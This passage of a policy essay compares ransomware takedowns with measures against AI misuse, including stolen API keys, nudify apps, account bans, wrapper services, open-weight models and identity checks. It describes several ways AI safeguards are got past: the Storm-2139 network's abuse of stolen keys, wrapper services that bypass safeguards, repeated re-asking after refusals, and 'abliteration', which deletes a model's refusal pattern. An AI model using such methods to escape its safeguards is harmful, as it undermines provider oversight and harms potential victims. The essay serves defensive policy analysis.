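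Paganini reports in *Microsoft took legal action against crooks* that Microsoft cancelled the stolen access and strengthened its safeguards, and that the court let it seize a website it called "instrumental" to the scheme and disrupt any further infrastructure it found. Microsoft could cancel only the keys it knew about. The website was a better target because the whole network relied on it, whichever customer's key a member was using.

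The seizure frightened the members. In a February 2025 post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft said they began guessing in their chat channels which of them the lawsuit referred to. Some posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers and blamed fellow members. Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States, but it withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

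This resembles the distrust that police spread among LockBit's affiliates, and Microsoft caused it with only a civil lawsuit. But the account comes from Microsoft, which had reason to present its lawsuit as effective. The company did not report how many abusive images the network had made before the seizure or whether its members made fewer afterwards. A member who leaves one network out of fear can still buy a key elsewhere. The case may have ended this group, but it did not close the market, since criminals were still selling stolen keys for several companies' models in 2026.

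### Apps that make fake nude images

Sellers of fake nude images are easier to find than Storm-2139 was, because they want ordinary people to visit their sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 one operator had settled, and ten of the sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California.

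The available traffic figures don't show whether the lawsuit's results against 10 of the 16 sites reduced use. The 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month before the lawsuit. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, estimated that 85 such sites together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. One visitor can make several visits, so use could have fallen or risen. A site that is inaccessible in California may also be doing as much business as before elsewhere.

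In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company behind a group of apps called CrushAI, which had repeatedly got its adverts past the checks on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had already been removing the adverts, but the company kept opening new accounts. A lawsuit makes it more expensive for one identifiable company to continue, but does little against a seller who stays anonymous.

Other companies have been reluctant to block these services. Indicator found that most of the 85 sites relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and that many let users log in with a Google account. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general urged payment companies and search engines to do more against such services. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found dozens of apps that could make fake nudes in both Apple's and Google's app stores, and each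 company then removed some of them.

Losing a supplier can force a site to close. Mr. Deepfakes, a large website for fake pornographic videos, closed in May 2025 and told its users that an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. It also said it had lost data, so the provider's decision may not have been the only cause. But the closure achieved more than the seizure of ALPHV's or LockBit's leak site, which the gangs replaced within days. A large public website with years of stored videos has much more to rebuild than a leak site.

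Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned apps for making fake nudes of people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers added the ban through an amendment that took effect in July, which gave sellers about four months to comply, block European users or hide their operations better.

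The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It should matter most to companies with European customers and a reputation to protect, including app stores, payment firms and the makers of general image tools. The scandal over Grok's images in early 2026 showed that such companies can be the source of the problem. An anonymous seller outside Europe has less to fear, and people who run an open-weight model at home don't need a seller.

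Researchers could measure the ban's effect by comparing countries, as others did with Britain's adverts against DDoS services. If visits to the best-known nudify sites fall from EU countries but not from other countries, the ban has probably reduced use of those sites. Users who hide their location would weaken the test, and researchers would also need to count visits to new sites.

### Account bans

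AI companies close far more accounts than courts and police do, and they can do it without anyone's permission. Microsoft said in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it would act against government hackers and cybercrime groups it caught using its AI services, for example by disabling their accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. That figure includes propaganda and surveillance as well as crime.

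Some of the people AI companies banned were sellers. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used its model Claude to write ransomware, then offered the ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic said this person seemed unable to build the difficult parts without Claude. If so, a ban would hurt this seller more than it would hurt a skilled programmer. But banning the seller could not undo any earlier sales, and Anthropic did not say whether the seller found another model.

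Others were ready to lose their accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one improvement to his program, and then abandoned the account. Banning accounts he had already abandoned did him no harm. OpenAI learned enough to recognise his methods and help get the malicious code removed from a public website, which probably hurt him more.

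Changing provider is also easy. OpenAI said in its October 2025 report that some of the people it had banned were also using other companies' models. A provider can see that an account has gone quiet but not that its owner has moved to a competitor, and no provider can see someone using an open-weight model on their own hardware. The number of closed accounts indicates how much misuse a company found, but nobody has published how often banned criminals return, so it's unclear how much misuse the bans stopped.

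A ban is more disruptive for a wrapper service than for an individual. Someone whose stolen ChatGPT account is banned can buy another for pennies, but a wrapper service has to find a new account, check that its method of bypassing the safeguards still works and keep its subscribers happy in the meantime. Google probably did Xanthorox more damage by revealing that the supposedly private service relied on Gemini than by closing its accounts, because Xanthorox could at least try to replace Gemini with one of the other commercial products it used.

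## Which lessons from ransomware carry over to AI misuse?

Some lessons from ransomware carry over to hosted AI models and the services that resell them, but few carry over to open-weight models, because nobody can seize a file that thousands of people have already copied. Acting after the fact would not be enough against a single person who wants help with a mass-casualty weapon.

### When a chokepoint held

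A target in the ransomware trade was worth hitting to the extent that many offenders depended on it, they could not replace it quickly, and authorities could both reach it and destroy offenders' trust in it, so that they stayed away even if it reopened.

Each of the four conditions went unmet in at least one takedown. Gootloader had too few known victims for its removal to show in the totals. Garantex had a successor ready before the seizure, and its money moved into a token that Tether could not freeze. ALPHV's affiliates were attacking at their usual rate again within weeks. The LockBit takedown came closest to meeting all four conditions, but affiliates could join RansomHub, so it damaged LockBit's brand far more than the ransomware trade as a whole.

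How long a service takes to replace can matter more than how many offenders use it. If every offender uses a service but can replace it in a day, offenders together lose about 0.3% of a year's work when it is taken down. If only one in twenty uses it but needs a year to replace it, they lose 5%. The conditions come from a few dozen actions, most of them badly measured, so they are better for comparing targets than for predicting results.

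| Layer | Many depend on it | Slow to replace | Within reach | Trust can be destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | yes, on a few companies | only if other providers refuse too | yes, at once | yes, since it can read what buyers thought was private |
| Stolen access | yes | no, accounts cost pennies | only the keys a provider finds | partly, scams already do this |
| Wrapper service | hundreds or thousands each | no, for most buyers | often, through its suppliers | yes |
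| Open-weight model | increasingly | no, copies are everywhere | no, once published | hardly, since users run it themselves |
| Payment | most paid services | for ordinary buyers, yes; for criminals, no | card companies and app stores, yes | little |
| Advertising | services that sell to the public | search and app stores, yes; Telegram, no | search and app stores, yes | yes, with decoy sites |

### A lawful company upstream

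A model provider can cut off a customer within minutes and without a court order. Ransomware gangs have had few suppliers that could do this, and the closest were Tether and Microsoft's code-signing service. A model provider also receives every prompt, whereas the FBI had to break into Hive to see what its affiliates were doing.

This advantage shrinks when several companies offer similar models. A wrapper service that loses one provider can move to another, so safeguards across the market are only as effective as those of the least careful company. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum users reported lighter safeguards on the Chinese model DeepSeek than on American models.

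Thieves soon replace stolen keys that providers cancel one at a time, much as booter operators replace seized domains, so providers might do better to reduce the supply. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the Storm-2139 network collected login credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources. Providers can search the same sources and cancel exposed keys before anyone abuses them, though this would sometimes break a paying customer's software.

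In payment and advertising, the market for misused AI resembles the market for DDoS attacks more than it resembles ransomware. Vu and colleagues describe how PayPal closed the accounts of booters (services that sell DDoS attacks) in 2017, which cut their revenue sharply and drove them to cryptocurrency. When the largest hacking forum banned booter adverts, the sellers scattered across Discord and Telegram and never regained a central meeting place. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have now almost disappeared from search results. Ransomware affiliates already hold cryptocurrency and know where to find each other. People who want a fake nude of a classmate are more like booter customers, so losing card payments and search results should deter more of them.

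### Files that nobody can seize

Open-weight models fail most of the test, but they are weaker than the best hosted ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks and a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched hosted models released four months earlier. In the network, it matched hosted models released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

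CAISI, which assesses AI models for the US government, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest American hosted models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

If every provider cut an offender off, he would therefore lose about half a year of AI progress. That is a bigger loss than most affiliates suffered when an operator closed, because a rival's ransomware was usually about as good. But for any particular crime, the loss lasts only until an open-weight model can do what he needs, and he can keep that model's file for good. Built-in refusals did little to slow AISI's testers, who asked again a few times when another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task.

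The price of using these models is also falling. In AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, though Opus got further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score has been falling by a factor of 3.2 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5 on another. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. If that cost fell at the slower rate, it would be about $310 after a year and under $100 after two. Nobody knows whether the cost of hacking will fall as it has for mathematics, but criminals who can't afford an attack today may be able to soon.

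AISI regards the gap before a capability becomes available without safeguards as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses. Ransomware takedowns also gave victims time, but few could know when to use it. With AI, defenders can estimate roughly how long they have.

### No ransom to refuse

The most encouraging trend in ransomware is that a smaller share of victims now pay, but this has no counterpart in most AI misuse. A company with locked files knows it is dealing with a criminal and can refuse to pay, whereas a clerk who pays a forged invoice thinks he is paying a supplier. The person shown in a fake nude has no payment to refuse, because the seller is paid by the user who ordered the picture.

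Refusing to pay can still work when criminals use AI for extortion, whether through ransomware or threats to publish a fabricated image. In the other cases, someone else has to stop the payment. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a card company can stop processing payments for a nudify site. Neither has to persuade thousands of frightened victims not to pay, but each sees only part of what is going on.

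AI misuse that involves no ransom is also harder to measure. Coveware can report each quarter how many of its clients paid, but no comparable data exists for fake nudes, and companies often take weeks to discover fraud.

### A fraud subscription

EvilTokens is the AI case most like ransomware. It had paying customers, an operator and suppliers, and it harmed many victims in similar ways, so early victims could reveal the service before it reached later ones. It compromised about 1,600 inboxes a month on average, so acting in May instead of September would have spared more than 6,000 if customers hadn't moved elsewhere.

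That condition may not hold, as with Tycoon 2FA, which Microsoft disrupted in March 2026. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports at least 30 suspected incidents in three days early that month. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), phishing linked to Tycoon 2FA then fell 92% below its earlier average. Both can be true if the service survived the first days and then declined. But Microsoft's figure counts only phishing linked to Tycoon 2FA, and device-code phishing surged in April. A takedown can nearly eliminate a service while reducing the crime it supports by much less.

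Contacting customers, as police did in the LockBit case, could make them less willing to move to another service. In the booter market, Dutch police announced in chat channels that they had seized databases, and officers visited some registered users. After another operation in December 2024, police identified 300 users for further action. Police could start with Coinbase's list of more than 700 addresses that paid EvilTokens, though they may not be able to identify the owner of every address.

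### An app for fake nudes

The market for fake nudes is much larger and far more public. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harm, counted over 40 million unique visitors a month to the sites in its report *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Only two of the 163 that were accessible from Britain in April 2026 checked that users were adults.

Search engines could probably do the most to reduce visits, by removing the sites from their results. For the ten largest sites, 25% of visits came from search engines, compared with 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display adverts. But 52% came from people who went straight to the address, and some of them may first have seen it in an advert. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 adverts for such tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Ten leading sites drew over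 10 million visits in October of that year, 4% more than six months earlier.

App stores control the other main route. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested apps found by searching the stores. It found that 18 of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could make images of nude or undressed women. The stores' search suggestions led to more such apps. Apple and Google can remove these apps themselves, and most iPhone users have no easy alternative to Apple's store.

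Removing an app cannot undo the harm it has already done. Victims of the Hive ransomware gang could unlock their files with a key from the FBI, but nobody can recall an AI-generated picture that has spread through a school, just as nobody can recall the stolen data that gangs publish on leak sites. Takedowns can reduce the number of future victims, and they probably work best on people who act on impulse and would not bother to set up a model at home.

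### One buyer and a weapon

Neither approach helps if one person asks an AI model for help with a weapon meant to kill large numbers of people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the expected harm from cyberattacks into four factors:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

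The same formula shows why the weapon case is different. Fraud involves many attackers and attempts, and each success does limited damage, so a takedown that prevents a third of the attempts prevents about a third of the harm. In the weapon case, there may be only one attacker and one attempt, which would do enormous damage if it succeeded. Police who act after that prevent none of the harm. There are also no earlier victims to raise the alarm, no gang whose reputation police could ruin, and perhaps no seller to arrest.

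The defence has to work at the moment of the request or before it. Suppose a hosted model wrongly helps with one dangerous request in a hundred, and each try is independent. A buyer who tried 100 different wordings would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the provider closed his account after three tries and he could not open another, his chance would be 3%. Real attempts are not independent, and the buyer would still need materials and skill to turn an answer into a weapon. But the example shows why a ban that has little effect on a fraudster with many accounts could matter a great deal here, provided the buyer cannot come back under another name.

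The FBI monitored the Hive ransomware group for seven months while attacks continued, because agents could give victims decryption keys. An AI provider could not justify waiting like that with a buyer who intends to misuse its model, since it would have no similar way to undo the harm. It would have to refuse the buyer and alert the police.

An open-weight model with the relevant abilities would remove these protections, because nobody counts the attempts on a private computer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that removable safeguards are also a problem for biological capabilities. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities, so the delay in biology could be longer or shorter. For this buyer, the developer's decision to publish the model matters most, and it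 may come long before he asks his first question.

### Will buyers run models themselves?

Closing services that sell access to AI models may seem pointless if criminals can download one for free. Removing a model's safeguards has become easy. Lin and colleagues describe a method, abliteration, that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and deletes it without retraining. They also found 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones.

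But buyers still pay for criminal services. Hughes and colleagues explain that criminal software was once sold as a product, which many customers could not make work. Sellers earned more by combining the software with help and selling it as a service. EvilTokens reportedly cost $500 a month, which would buy about 42 billion tokens at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price in the AISI test. Few customers can have used anywhere near that many, so they were paying mainly for the rest of the package, including hosted pages, ready-made emails on 44 themes and customer support, which a downloaded model does not supply.

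People who make fake nudes seek a different kind of convenience. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* says that the apps its researchers identified had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, or about 25 cents per download. Many people probably downloaded them for other purposes, such as swapping faces in holiday photos, but the low average suggests that most users pay little or nothing. They choose an app because it is easy, and a site that requires cryptocurrency is harder to use.

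The objection is therefore right about skilled attackers and organised groups, but mostly wrong about people who want a finished product. It may become stronger, because if AI can build the whole product, fewer criminals will need to buy one. Greig reports that investigators found EvilTokens was itself largely "vibe coded", meaning its makers had AI write the software from plain-language instructions.

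### Will pressure drive users to models nobody controls?

A stricter provider may no longer be able to monitor the people it turns away. The forum users turned to open-weight models after late 2024, then widely adopted Claude in 2026. This suggests that pressure moved some people away from hosted models for a while and that the quality of those models drew many back. Fewer may return as open-weight models improve.

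Displacing an offender sets him back, but investigators also lose evidence. A provider that leaves a fraudster's account open can learn his methods, as police did when they infiltrated ransomware gangs, but it also helps him in the meantime. Whether to ban him depends on how much more he gains from the hosted model than from one he could run at home. Watching him for a few weeks may be more useful than a ban if the difference is small, but the provider should cut him off if it is large.

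Governments could instead try to restrict the open-weight models themselves, but this would hurt lawful users. AISI notes that people can run these models without sending data to a company, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that researchers need access to the model files for some kinds of safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He opposes releasing models with dangerous abilities.

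Both arguments depend on what the model can do. If a model can find software flaws, defenders can use it to fix them, so publishing it has benefits to weigh against the harm. The general public has no comparable defensive use for help with a mass-casualty weapon. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not yet cover open models, so its checks fall on the companies that can already monitor their customers.

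### Customer checks

Some AI providers already check users' identities. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* compares OpenAI's requirement to checks by banks and gambling sites. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic may ask some consumers for identification, and that it promises to use the data only to confirm identity, not to train models.

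The record of money laundering is reason for caution about how much such checks achieve. AudiA6 used fraudulent accounts to get around the exchanges' identity checks, and a thief with a stolen key doesn't need an account. Checks would raise the price of each new account, which would hurt people who discard accounts after one use and make it harder for a lone buyer to keep trying, but they would do less against professionals.

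Identity checks reduce the privacy of honest users, who may not want their identity attached to a question about an illness or a political problem. People without accepted documents could lose access altogether. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns of fragmentation, exclusion and capture when access to the most capable models is restricted. A sensible compromise would be to require identification only for the abilities that could do the most damage, and not for ordinary conversation.

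*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that the US government have companies that supply computing power for AI verify their customers, as banks do. The main aims are to oversee advanced AI development and better enforce export controls. The checks might expose a large wrapper service that rents its own machines, but not somebody running a small model at home.

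### Shared reports and better measurement

Companies could also tell each other about abuse, because a wrapper service that switches providers keeps operating in the same way. A provider that found a text like the one Kriminal attached to every request could share it with other providers without revealing anything about individual customers. Payment addresses and web domains would be similarly useful. The companies that acted against EvilTokens came together for one case, and a standing arrangement would save the time it takes to assemble such a group.

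Sharing names would be riskier. If one company wrongly labelled a security researcher a criminal, the researcher could lose access to every major model on the same day and not know whom to ask for a correction. A system for sharing names would therefore need a right of appeal and expiry dates for reports.

The easiest reform is to agree on how to measure the results before acting. Vu and colleagues could assess the booter seizures because they had prepared by recording active booters' attack counts every Monday, testing the services and ranking them by size. When police seized the domains, visitors landed on a page that the researchers hosted, which logged 20.7 million events. The log included visitors' IP addresses, so similar projects need rules on who may see the data and how long to keep it.

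The four factors in Murray and colleagues' model would make a good checklist for an AI case. For a service like EvilTokens, investigators would record the number of paying customers, the attacks each one launched, the share that broke into an inbox and the money lost per inbox. After the takedown, they would keep recording all four for its main rivals, to help tell whether customers had moved to a competitor or given up. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, because AI risk modelling is a young science and their method has limitations. Their experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, so real counts would be especially useful.

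Collecting a baseline could delay a takedown while the number of victims grows. But Microsoft presumably keeps records of past device-code sign-ins, so for a service like EvilTokens it could reconstruct much of the baseline without waiting. The companies would only need to decide in advance what to publish, including figures that might make the operation look like a failure.
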